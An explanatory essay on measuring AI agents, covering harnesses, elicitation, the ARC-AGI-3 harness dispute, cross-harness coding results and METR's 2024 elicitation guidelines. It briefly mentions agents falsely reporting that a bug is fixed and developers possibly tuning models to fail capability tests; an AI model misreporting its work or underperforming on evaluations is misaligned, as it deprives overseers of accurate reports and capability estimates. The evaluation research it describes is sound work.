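# What an AI agent can do by itself, what it gains from tools, memory, examples and search, and how to count the cost of elicitation

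## The parts of an agent and the sources of its success

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a multi-step task, such as repairing a program or booking a flight, by taking actions and responding to their results. Its central part is a model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on numerical weights fixed during training. In most current agents, this is a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software around the model, called a harness or scaffold, handles everything else, such as running commands and recording what has happened so far.

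Developers and government institutes measure agents by giving them tasks and counting the successes. They use the scores to compare models, choose products and judge whether a system is dangerous. The scores depend on the model's weights, but also on the harness, the prompt and the number of attempts allowed. People disagree about how much of the result is due to the model.

*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) describes an agent with the formula Agent = Model + Harness, where the harness is all the code, configuration and execution logic outside the model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) puts more emphasis on the harness, arguing that a practical agent is better understood as a model operating inside a harness than as a model with extras attached. Usage is not yet settled. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* reserves "scaffolding"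 for the system prompt, tool descriptions and output format, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model. The wider sense of "harness", which covers both, is more useful for interpreting scores, because a change to either can change them.

### One bug, step by step

Suppose a user complains that a website's search results are missing their last page. The code divides the number of results by the page size and rounds down, so 45 results at ten to a page give four pages instead of five. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in enough detail to trace how it would work on this bug. Bolin's own example is an edit to a documentation file, but the mechanism is the same.

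The harness first assembles a prompt. It contains:

- OpenAI's general instructions for that particular model
- a list of tools with their parameters
- a message about which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission
- any standing instructions from the user
- the current folder and the type of command shell
- the user's complaint

At this point the prompt holds none of the code in the repository, the folder where the project lives.

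The model's output is then either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call. Here the model would probably first ask to search the repository for the word "page". That request is only text in a fixed format, and the model can't run anything itself. The harness parses the request, runs the command on the user's machine, appends the request and the command's output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. In later rounds, the model might ask to open the file with the faulty line, run the project's tests, change the line so that it rounds up, and run the tests again. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call.

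In that closing message, the agent may say it fixed the bug when it didn't. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, therefore separates an agent's report from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For the bug, the outcome is whether the changed code works.

Codex resends the full record with every request, so the growing prompt serves as the agent's working memory. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes memory as largely a product of the harness, with the model contributing only its attention to the text the harness gives it. The harness can also supply memory that persists across sessions, as in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents whose harness includes such a memory in the system prompt. If the agent had saved a note that the full test suite takes ten minutes and a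 shorter one exists, a later session could begin with that note in the prompt.

The model's context window limits how long the record can grow. This window is the maximum number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in one call, counting input and output together, and an agent may make hundreds of tool calls on one task. Once the record passes a threshold, Codex compacts it into a shorter list of items. In an early version, the user had to start compaction by hand, and the model wrote a summary that became the new starting point. Compaction now runs automatically, and the list includes an encrypted item meant to preserve more of the model's understanding of the conversation than a summary would.

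Other harnesses drop the oldest entries. Suppose the first search also turned up a second function that relies on the old rounding. If the harness drops that entry, the model may repair the search page but break the second function, and the score will seem to reflect poor programming. Zhu and colleagues point out that a model that solves a long task when the harness can retrieve old entries may fail the same task when the harness discards them. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) counts context management among the essential parts of a harness.

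### Elicitation and its forms

Elicitation is any work done after training to bring out better performance on a task. In the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the purpose is to "unlock or enhance" a model's latent abilities. Those are two different claims, and much of the argument over elicited scores turns on which of them is true in a given case. For the missing page of search results, the main forms would look like this:

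- Prompting changes the instructions, for instance by adding "reproduce the fault before you edit anything".
- Worked examples put solved cases into the prompt, say three earlier bug reports with the patches that fixed them.
- Tools extend what the agent can do or look up: a command line, a Python interpreter, access to the web.
- Memory carries information from earlier steps or sessions into the current one.
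- Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of data, perhaps thousands of repaired bugs, and so changes the weights themselves.
- Search produces many candidate patches and keeps the best, which requires some way of telling which one is best.
- Hints pass on information about the task, such as the name of the faulty file.

Testers combine these freely. The AI Security Institute also lists set-ups in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. All of these methods add to the elicitation cost of a score, which is the computation, money, human labour, data and task-relevant information used to reach it.

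### Who contributed what

An agent's success in producing a working patch can have three sources. Built-in capacity is what the model achieves from its weights under a stated minimal harness. In this case, the model knew the programming language and recognized that rounding down loses the last five results. Recruited capacity is what the agent adds by finding and using, on its own initiative, the tools, memory and information within its reach. This agent searched for the right file without being told which one to open, and ran the tests to check its repair. Supplied help is what developers, users or experimenters add, such as the worked examples, the fine-tuning, a harness designed for the task, the hint, or the choice of one patch out of twenty. The agent's unaided performance combines built-in and recruited capacity, with no task-specific help. It differs from the practical resource available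 to a given user, which includes all the help that user can supply.

Although OpenAI's engineers supplied the command line, it makes more sense to list it in the description of the harness than to count every search and test run as outside help. The agent has the same command line for every task, and it contains no information about page counts, so the agent should get credit for deciding to use it and using it well. A tool that somebody built for the task at hand should count as outside help. For example, a script that lists every suspicious rounding operation in the repository has done much of the debugging in advance.

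Notes are harder to classify. The note about the slow tests counts as recruited capacity if the agent wrote it unprompted, from its own work. If the harness requires a note after every session, an engineer contributed the habit. If the note records the user's remark last week that the page-counting code is fragile, it gives the agent a human hint that looks like the agent's own discovery. A tester can't distinguish these cases by reading the note and would need a log of where its contents came from.

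Some prompts encode an engineer's method. Zhu and colleagues compare the prompt of BFCL, a benchmark for tool calls, with that of smolagents, a general-purpose harness. The BFCL prompt has about 200 words and specifies only an output format. The smolagents prompt has about 2,000 and adds worked examples, a procedure for surveying the facts and planning, and a step for replanning. They argue that reporting both results as "the model's tool-use score" credits the model with the quality of the prompt without saying so, which seems right. A recipe written for debugging tasks is supplied help, while a general instruction to plan first, the same for every task, is closer to the shell and belongs in the description of the harness.

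The border moves over time, though. Models increasingly acquire such habits in the later stages of training, as Zhu and colleagues also note, and once a recipe is in the weights, it counts as built-in. The classification depends on where a contribution is located at the time of the test, regardless of who first thought of it.

### Why no score is free of a harness

One might hope for a purer number by stripping the harness away. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, explain why this can't be done completely. The core of a language model is a function from a list of tokens to a list of scores, one score *z* for each token in the vocabulary. On its own it neither accepts a question in English nor returns an answer. Somebody has to add a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and then a rule that turns the scores into probabilities.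 The usual rule is the softmax with a temperature *T*:

P(token *i*) = exp(*zᵢ* / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ* / *T*)

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. Finally, a rule determines how the next token is picked, such as always taking the most likely one or drawing at random. Any of these choices can change the answer.

Harding and Sharadin class all of this, along with prompts and tools, as background conditions. They admit that the boundary is largely conventional and suggest that whatever evaluators hold fixed across every test may as well count as part of the model. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) takes an engineering view and treats a single question to a model as a degenerate case of an agent call, with one call and no external actions.

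Bug fixing needs an even larger minimal harness, because a model without a tool interface cannot act on a repository. A tester could paste the code into the prompt and ask for a patch, but then a person has picked the files, and finding the right file is a good part of the job in this example. So "built-in" always means "under a stated minimal harness", such as a shell, a one-paragraph prompt, a fixed temperature and a single attempt. Two testers who use different minimal harnesses may measure different built-in capacities for the same weights without either making a mistake.

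### Competence, performance and "trying"

An agent can fail because it lacks an ability or because something stops it from showing one. Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, call what a system knows its competence and what it does its performance. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to machines, using infants and chimpanzees as examples. Babies drop their toys as though they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed them objects floating without support, they stared longer, as if surprised.

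Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Firestone asks for "species-fair" comparisons, which allow for each system's constraints before anyone draws conclusions from its failures.

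Agents often run into obstacles of this kind. Some harnesses reject a tool call because of a misplaced comma, while others repair the call and run it. An agent whose search command never runs will fail the bug task for reasons that have little to do with its programming ability.

Harding and Sharadin base a definition of ability on this distinction. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". More precisely, a model is able to do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across test questions when its output is best explained as directed at X. They propose a behavioural test for "trying", which here implies no will or intention. The output should change when the tester alters something relevant to X and stay the same when the alteration is irrelevant.

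If a prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, the answer 57 is correct. But it stays the same when the tester changes 23 to 24, so it doesn't show that the model can add. Likewise, a model that memorised a published patch would probably still reproduce it after a tester moved the fault elsewhere. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) has since adopted the conditional definition and the distinction between competence and performance.

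The weak spot in the definition is the phrase "some set of background conditions". The clause about trying rules out a prompt that contains the finished patch for the model to copy, but it does not clearly rule out one that names the file and explains that the rounding is wrong. With that second prompt, the model still has to write the repair, and its output may well pass the behavioural test. Under a literal reading of the definition, that model can fix the bug. An employer would more likely conclude that it can carry out a repair once somebody else has found the fault.

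Harding and Sharadin could answer that these are two different abilities and that testers should specify which one they are testing. For claims about a particular deployment, they require evaluators to state which conditions are fixed and which may vary. That is good practice, but it leaves the evaluator to decide what help to allow. An ability is also easier to establish than to rule out, because reliable success under one set of conditions is enough to establish it, while a model that fails under every set a tester has tried might still succeed under another.

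Which conditions to allow depends on what the tester wants to find out. To find out which model is better, Zhu and colleagues would put every model in the same harness, so that differences in score come from the models. Harding and Sharadin think identical conditions can be unfair, since different obstacles hinder different models, and would look for the conditions that suit each model best. The AI Security Institute asks what a system can be made to do, because it worries about underestimating what a skilled and malicious user could achieve. A buyer may care more about the effort required, such as whether the agent fixed a bug on its first attempt from a one-line complaint or needed 200 candidate patches and an afternoon of an engineer's time. A report that says only that an agent fixed 80 bugs out of 100 partly answers the Institute's question, since the system can evidently do at least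 that much. To compare models, a reader would also need a rival's result and the conditions behind both, and a buyer would need to know how many attempts and how much human work the fixes took.

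## The view that only the model should vary

Suppose one model fixes 62 bugs out of 100 and another fixes 55, each in a harness built by its own developer. The first model may have fixed more because it is better at programming, because its harness keeps better records, or because somebody spent a month tuning its prompt. Zhu and colleagues call this the identification problem, because we can't tell from the two scores which part of the system made the difference. They propose running every model in the same harness, following the usual experimental practice of varying one thing at a time.

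A little notation shows what this achieves. Let S(*m*, *h*) be the score of model *m* in harness *h*, and split it into a part that depends only on the model, a part that depends only on the harness, and a part for how well the two fit together:

S(*m*, *h*) = a(*m*) + b(*h*) + c(*m*, *h*)

If two models run in two different harnesses, the gap between their scores mixes all three parts. If they share a harness, b(*h*) cancels:

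S(*m₁*, *h*) − S(*m₂*, *h*) = a(*m₁*) − a(*m₂*) + c(*m₁*, *h*) − c(*m₂*, *h*)

The case for a fixed harness is that b(*h*) can be large and doesn't depend on the model. The main objection is that the two c terms can also be large, and they don't cancel.

### Where the unwanted differences come from

Some of the differences come from the service or software used to run the model. A content filter on Microsoft's Azure service may block a request before the model reads it, even though the same request succeeds through OpenAI's own interface, and a grader who sees only a missing answer will blame the agent. When testers run an open model on their own machines, the inference engine (the program that does the arithmetic) can slightly change the output. This hardly matters for a single question, but an agent makes many decisions in a row, and one different tool call early on can lead it to a different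 file and change what it does afterwards.

The next layer is the prompt, which is ten times as long in smolagents as in BFCL. The smolagents prompt includes examples, planning steps and a rule against repeating an identical tool call. That rule should help a model that tends to get stuck repeating the same step. BFCL's developers left out such aids because they wanted to test models without them.

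Harnesses also present the same history in different ways. When a tool call fails, smolagents stores the error in a separate field labeled as an error. In τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools while talking to a simulated user, the error is added to a flat chat history as another message. Zhu and colleagues expect a model to recover more often when errors are labeled and to stall more often under BFCL, where they are not. This prediction is plausible, but they give no success rates to support it.

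Models that nominally have the same tools may still get different descriptions of them, because companies have different rules for defining a tool. OpenAI accepts only certain characters in a tool's name and rejects at least one type of input that Google accepts. Google rejects some of the keywords that describe a tool's inputs. A tester has to either write a definition that satisfies both companies or give the two models different descriptions of the same tool.

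The last layer is the world outside the harness, and here Zhu and colleagues did run a comparison. They gave the same agent, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, three web-search questions from BFCL, each once with saved copies of the web pages and once on the live web. One question asks who, in April 2025, was the richest billionaire from the country that produces the world's most expensive tea. With the saved pages, the agent correctly answered Zhang Yiming. On the live web, the top search result was a Wikipedia list with an outdated sentence, and the agent answered Zhong Shanshan after the same number of steps. On the second question, the agent could not confirm a headmaster's name on the live web because the school's website had started to block automated visitors, and it ran out of steps.

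The third case is less clear-cut. The question depends on an athlete's hometown, and the town that the live search engine ranked first was not the one the question's author had in mind. Zhu and colleagues attribute the error to changes in the search index. It could equally be due to the question, which has two defensible readings, and in that case freezing the pages would make the score reproducible but would not correct the answer key. Three hand-picked questions can't show how often these problems occur, but they do show that sound steps can lead to a wrong answer and that nobody could tell this from the log alone.

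### The wind tunnel

Zhu and colleagues want agents to be tested with one way of calling the model, one memory format, one way of reading tool calls, and environments that testers can reset to exactly the same state. They suggest starting with smolagents. Each benchmark would keep its own tasks and tools but share the setup around them. Engineers compare wing sections in a similar way, using a wind tunnel with the same air density, temperature and speed, without expecting the tunnel to reproduce real flight.

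They intend a fixed harness to show only which model contributes more under the same conditions. It can't show which agent product is best, and they see no reason for companies to stop improving their harnesses. Because the aim is to compare models, they also reject the suggestion to test every model inside a commercial product such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic tunes that harness for its own models, so a rival model's score would partly measure how well it works in a harness designed for others.

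Within that limit, the argument about b(*h*) is hard to fault. A company deciding which model to build its own harness around, or a researcher asking whether this year's model is better than last year's, needs the harness part to cancel. That doesn't settle whether using one harness for every model is enough, which a 2026 dispute over a set of puzzle games tested.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

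ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The agent receives each frame as text, chooses an action, and must work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all the games, and the score compares the number of actions an agent needs with a human baseline. The nonprofit behind the benchmark ran all models in one plain harness, reasoning that this would expose a model's weaknesses and treat all developers equally.

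OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in that harness, which the company found odd for a model that had finished long video games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the model produces private reasoning before each action, and that the harness discarded this reasoning afterward. At the next turn, the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest entries once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and compacted long records, as the company's own products do. On the benchmark's public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

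The benchmark's owners responded by adding a second official condition. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, defines the two as follows. In the Standard harness, a model can carry forward whatever notes it chooses to keep throughout a game. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning state from one request to the next, in a form the tester can't read, and compacts long conversations. Astra was OpenAI's new flagship model, and ARC Prize ran it in both at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

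| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

The adapter raised the score by 36 points at max effort and 60 points at medium. The score depended heavily on how much the model reasoned at each turn in the Standard harness, but barely changed with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the small differences among the adapter scores (98.4, 98.6, 99.9) probably mean nothing.

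### Why better memory cost less

The richer memory cost less in every row of the table, by about a third at max effort and by more than half at high and medium effort, even though it gave the model more to read.

Suppose that after forty moves an agent has worked out that stepping on a blue tile opens a door. Unless it kept its reasoning or wrote a note, at move 41 it has to infer the rule again from the list of moves, and the developer charges for every token it uses to do so. OpenAI found that Sol reasoned less before each action once it could see its earlier thoughts. Sol also played more coherently, so it needed fewer moves and therefore fewer calls to the model, since each move is a separate call. Compaction helps further by keeping the record short.

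The same mechanism explains why maximum effort was the cheapest setting in the Standard harness and medium the most expensive. ARC Prize attributes this to the number of actions. More reasoning per turn led Astra to finish games in fewer turns, which saved more than the extra reasoning cost.

A more direct comparison uses only the cases in which Astra solved the same game at the same effort in both harnesses. Across these 167 pairs, according to TNW, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. Astra could solve these games even in the Standard harness, so the saving might differ on harder games. But since every run in this comparison succeeded, the adapter can't have used fewer tokens only because failed runs are long.

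### Which numbers belong together

Commentators compared several of these scores that aren't comparable. Sol's 7.8% and 38.3% come from different sets of games. ARC Prize tests leading models on an unpublished Semi-Private set, which Agentpedia, a guide site, identifies as the source of the 7.8%. OpenAI obtained the 38.3% on the public games. Comparing these two scores suggests a fivefold gain from two settings, but the proper comparison, 13.3% against 38.3% on the public games, gives a little under threefold. There is also no easy way to convert scores between the sets. ARC Prize considers the public games harder and expects lower scores on them, but Sol scored higher on them with the plain harness.

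The same problem undermines the claim that Sol beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, and notes that Opus 5 earned its score in the official harness. The Decoder guesses that Opus 5 would also have gained from its own harness. TNW reports that Opus 5 later cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. This supports the guess, though a harness that a third party built for the purpose differs from two general settings.

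The comparison that spread set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses as well as different models. OpenAI led with the 99.9% on its launch page. Fortune (2026) found that the draft for journalists had listed 98.6%, which matches the max-effort run in the adapter, and that the live page later showed 99.99%. TNW published the mismatched comparison and later corrected it. The like-for-like scores, both from the Standard harness, are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

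TNW's title is also wrong to treat one of Astra's scores as the model's and the other as the harness's. The Decoder makes a similar mistake when it describes the official harness as a test of pure model performance without external aids. Both of ARC Prize's harnesses provide memory. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, where it plays with a notebook. Deciding what to write down and using it forty moves later are recruited capacity in the sense used here, and the Standard harness tests them along with the ability to work out a game. In the adapter, software preserves the reasoning automatically, so a model that takes poor notes loses much less than it would in the Standard harness. Neither harness contains information about any particular game.

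The adapter alone doesn't explain the 99.9% either. Sol had the same two features in OpenAI's July experiment and reached only 38.3%, though on different games. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol, while the adapter added 36 points to Astra's score at max effort. Astra needed both the stronger model and its memory to reach 99.9%.

ARC Prize has kept both numbers as separate results. François Chollet, one of its founders, gave the Standard result as 66% in a post, but the published table has 62.7%. In its testing policy, as of 23 November 2026, ARC Prize still listed both harnesses, said they were for answering different questions, and promised to report and label their results separately. The notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also describe both harnesses. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with a provider adapter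 in results of 4 December. This claim comes from a single minor news site, so it deserves some caution.

### A fixed harness is not a neutral one

OpenAI objected to more than its low score. It trains its models to work with retained reasoning and compaction, so a harness that discards the reasoning puts them in conditions they weren't trained for. Another developer's model, trained to write down everything important, might be barely affected. Identical conditions would then favour the second model, which is the effect represented by the c term in the notation above.

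OpenAI has an obvious interest in this argument, and its experiment involved only its own models. It therefore can't show that the plain harness hurt OpenAI more than anyone else. Better evidence comes from Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, who moved open models between coding harnesses. Their software sits between a harness and its model, translating the messages, so that almost any model can run in a harness built for another. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and allowed one attempt at each. Four of the models had undergone fine-tuning on records of coding agents at work, two of them on records from a harness called OpenHands. The other two are the general models from which developers made them. The figures are percentages of issues solved:

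| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before fine-tuning | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego, from Qwen3-32B | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA, from Qwen3-32B | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1, from Qwen3-32B | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, before fine-tuning | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius, from Qwen3-30B | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

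SWE-Lego and Nebius are two models trained on OpenHands records. In OpenHands they are about equal, since a gap of three points on 500 issues could easily be chance. In OpenCode, Nebius leads by 27 points. In mini-swe-agent, a minimal harness of about 100 lines, SWE-Lego leads by 17. A tester who ran both models in any one of these harnesses would get a reproducible answer about which is better, but the answer would depend on which harness the tester chose.

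SWE-Lego scored 8.4% in OpenCode because it writes its tool calls in a format that OpenCode can't read, so in most runs it never carried out an action. It did worse there than the general model it came from, although it had clearly learned a lot about fixing bugs. Firestone's distinction between competence and performance is meant to identify this kind of obstacle.

Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the divergence and that the general models score comparably across harnesses. Their table supports only a weaker version of this, because Qwen3-32B, which has none of the fine-tuning, still falls 21 points, from 29.0% to 8.0%. The smallest spread among the fine-tuned models is larger, at 28 points for SERA, but Qwen3-32B loses nearly three quarters of its successes and SERA about half. The OpenHands scores of the four fine-tuned models are previously published figures,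 while Thangarajah and colleagues ran the other three harnesses themselves, so different testing conditions may explain part of any drop from the OpenHands scores. The gaps among the other three harnesses don't have this problem, and they are large enough to show that the fine-tuned models' scores depend on the harness.

A second experiment gives cleaner evidence, because the researchers did the training themselves. They fine-tuned another general model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on 576 successful Claude Code sessions, each with a planning phase followed by the repair. Its score rose from 42.8% to 52.8% in Claude Code, from 46.0% to 47.6% in OpenCode, and from 35.4% to 39.2% in mini-swe-agent. Claude Code thus replaced OpenCode as the model's best harness. Most of the improvement appeared only in the harness that supplied the training data, though the researchers emphasise that the gains carried over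 to harnesses not used in the training, and some gain probably did carry over to mini-swe-agent.

They suspect that the model mainly learns a harness's style of planning: how it divides up the work, when it stops exploring and starts editing, and what it does after a failure. A plan written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, raised the untrained Qwen3-Coder-30B's score in Claude Code from 42.8% to 57.8%. They credit this gain entirely to the quality of the plan. But the planner could spend up to 500 turns exploring the repository first, so the plan may also have included the location of the fault. Planning style remains a reasonable hypothesis for the differences between harnesses, but the unreadable tool calls show that it isn't the only cause.

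All of these are open models of about 30 billion weights, far from the frontier. A developer with more resources can train on many harnesses, which might make its models less sensitive to the choice of harness. Training on records in many formats was not enough by itself for Nex-N1, whose score still fell to 26.2% in OpenCode and 15.6% in mini-swe-agent.

### What can replace a single neutral harness

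The wind tunnel analogy fails here because a model, unlike a wing, may have been trained in one particular test setup. Zhu and colleagues require only that each choice about the harness be explicit and the same for every model, which controls for b(*h*) but not for the c terms. Their preferred harness, smolagents, has its own conventions, and models trained on many similar prompts would presumably do better in it. They also compare a controlled test to a written examination and argue that a candidate who fails it is unlikely to succeed on the job. But a candidate may fail because the examiner took away notes that the job would allow, and Sol's result on ARC-AGI-3 is a fair example of this.

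The most direct reply is to use several harnesses. Thangarajah and colleagues recommend including at least one that was not used in training, and preferably reporting a list of scores instead of a single number. If one model leads in every harness, the claim that it is better no longer depends much on the choice of harness. If the order changes, as with SWE-Lego and Nebius, neither is better in general. An average would hide this, and its value would depend on which harnesses the tester included. But testing costs rise with every harness, and some combinations of model and harness don't work. When the researchers tried to connect their models to OpenAI's Codex, the program froze after 10 to 18 exchanges and produced no patches.

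Zhu and colleagues expect any standard to become outdated, so they propose numbered versions. Each score would include its version number, nobody would compare scores across versions directly, and changes would follow public discussion of documented faults. MLPerf, a family of benchmarks for computer hardware, already works this way. If ARC-AGI-3 had used numbered versions, the discovery that its harness discarded reasoning could have led to a version 2 with new scores. Versioning allows such faults to be corrected, but it can't make any one version neutral, and each new version interrupts the record of progress unless somebody reruns the older models. A written standard also has to match what evaluators do. ARC Prize's policy caps each run at $10,000, but every Astra run in the table above cost more.

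ARC Prize publishes two scores side by side, which seems the best available compromise for a benchmark that many people quote. The Standard score supports comparisons between developers under a common interface, though that interface may suit some models better than others. This matters less when the models come from the same developer. OpenAI designed both Sol and Astra to work with retained reasoning, so the Standard harness handicaps both, and the jump from 7.8% to 62.7% is hard to attribute to a difference in fit. The adapter score is closer to what a customer would get with the developer's own settings. But "Provider Adapter" can mean different software for each provider, so comparing adapter scores from rival companies brings back the identification problem.

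A second score also needs a rule about what it may include. According to the blog Noqta, Chollet in July accepted general settings open to every customer but not harnesses made for the benchmark. The blog cites a test by ARC Prize in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness tuned to particular public games, scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another. Such tuning is a very narrow form of supplied help, whereas retained reasoning is available for any task.

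Astra scores 98% or more with the adapter harness at every effort level in the table, which leaves almost no room for a stronger model to score higher. On these games, only the Standard harness can still show a difference between them, even though it is less realistic.

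## The view that the strongest obtainable system should be tested

People who test models for dangerous abilities want to know what the best system that somebody could build around a model can do. A plain harness, the same for every model, may rank models fairly without measuring this. If ARC-AGI-3 had tested breaking into computer networks instead of playing puzzle games, Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness would have mattered less than its score with the adapter, because an intruder would use the adapter.

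Supporters of this view argue that a model's failure on a test is much weaker evidence about its abilities than a success. Suppose testers spend two days with a one-paragraph prompt and conclude that a model can't find security holes. A criminal group might spend three months building tools for the same model and fine-tuning it. The two-day test is almost no evidence of what that group would achieve. It would be informative only if the testers had about matched the effort and skill of the people who might later use the model.

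Some notation makes the assumptions explicit. Let *e* stand for everything people do to a model *m* after training, including the harness they put it in, and let S(*m*, *e*) be the resulting score. A group with a certain amount of skill, money and time can reach some set *R* of such set-ups. The most it could get from the model is

C(*m*, *R*) = max S(*m*, *e*) over all *e* in *R*

If the testers can use every set-up that the attackers can, then C(*m*, *R*) is at least as high for the testers as for the attackers, so a low value for the testers means a low value for the attackers. But the testers try only some of the set-ups available to them, so their best result is only a lower bound on their value. Treating a low test result as reassuring therefore assumes that the testers could use every set-up the attackers could, and that they found one that performs nearly as well as the best available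 to them.

More effort at elicitation can raise an agent's score substantially. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model now several generations old, a simple harness with a command shell, a Python shell and a file editor, and capped each run at 50 messages and two million tokens. The agent solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, while the best public harness built on the same model solved 62.2%. The best harnesses tend to use more computation and to include separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing tests and retrying, so part of the gap comes from what engineers knew about the benchmark. Still, a tester who stopped at the simple harness would have measured only about half of the obtainable score.

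### METR's guidelines of 2024

METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, made an early attempt to turn this argument into a procedure. In March 2024, it published guidelines on elicitation alongside an example protocol that a small team could carry out in about a month for a few million dollars (METR, 2024).

METR gave three reasons in the guidelines for not testing a model as it stands. Somebody might steal or download the weights and fine-tune them. Even if the weights are secure, a popular model's many users will try different prompts and tools. And an outside evaluator may suspect that the developer has adjusted the model to fail these tests while keeping most of the underlying abilities. Active elicitation makes such cheating harder.

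The testers use two sets of tasks, one for improving the agent and one they hold back for the final test. They first fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps, although fine-tuning may also add abilities. They then put it in the best harness they have. At a minimum, the harness must let the model reason in text before acting, use a command line, and work on tasks too long for its context window. If there are several versions of the model or the harness, the testers use the one that scores highest.

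After that, they read the records of failed runs and sort the failures by how easily more work could remove them:

| Kind of failure | Example | What the testers do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or the harness cuts off the instructions | Repair it, even during the final test, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Try to remove it on the practice tasks, but let it stand in the final test |
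| Tradeoff | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Choose either treatment while still working on the practice tasks |

In the example of the missing search page, an agent that finds the faulty line but only suggests that the user change it fails for a spurious reason. A little more training or a better prompt would probably fix this habit on all tasks. The failure is real if the model can't work out why rounding down loses the last five results. The failure is a tradeoff if an easy fix for one task may do harm on others. For example, an agent told to check less would finish on time but might miss errors on other tasks.

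The guidelines make a similar distinction for information. Testers may supply facts that help with any task, such as today's date or how the harness works. If the agent fails because it lacks a fact or hint specific to one task, the failure counts as real. The score therefore excludes the most obvious kind of help, such as naming the faulty file.

Testers may also count a failed run as a success if the cause was spurious, such as an ethical refusal. The final score can then describe an agent that nobody has built. This makes sense for an early warning, because an attacker could remove the refusals with a small amount of fine-tuning, but it would be a poor way to choose a product. It also gives the testers a lot of discretion, since a run that stopped because of a refusal might have failed later for a real reason. METR suggested that a habit should count as spurious only if an attentive person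 without expertise could spot and correct it, and if it recurs in the same direction. It also proposed that a third party review the records, and warned that excluding or repeating runs should never lower the total.

At the end of METR's procedure, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the agent's performance dramatically. METR admitted that nobody can rule out every improvement, since another team might try 100 strategies and find one that works, so the declaration covers only known methods that would predictably help. Ideally, a second team would then try to beat the score. METR had not yet run the whole procedure when it published the guidelines, and called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

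### The safety margin

Even a careful test describes only the methods of its day, so METR's protocol adds a safety margin for later improvements. Its scoring system makes such a margin easy to express. METR sorted tasks into levels by how long they take a person, with each level covering tasks four times as long as the one before. The testers average the agent's success rate within each level and add up the averages to get *L*. They convert this into a time horizon *H* in hours:

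H = 4^L / 60

One of METR's invented examples is an agent with success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the first five levels and zero on the rest. Its *L* is about 3.3, which gives a horizon of 1.7 hours. If the testers expect another six months of elicitation to add half a level, the expected horizon doubles to 3.4 hours, because 4^0.5 is 2. They should compare that figure, instead of 1.7 hours, with the threshold they consider dangerous.

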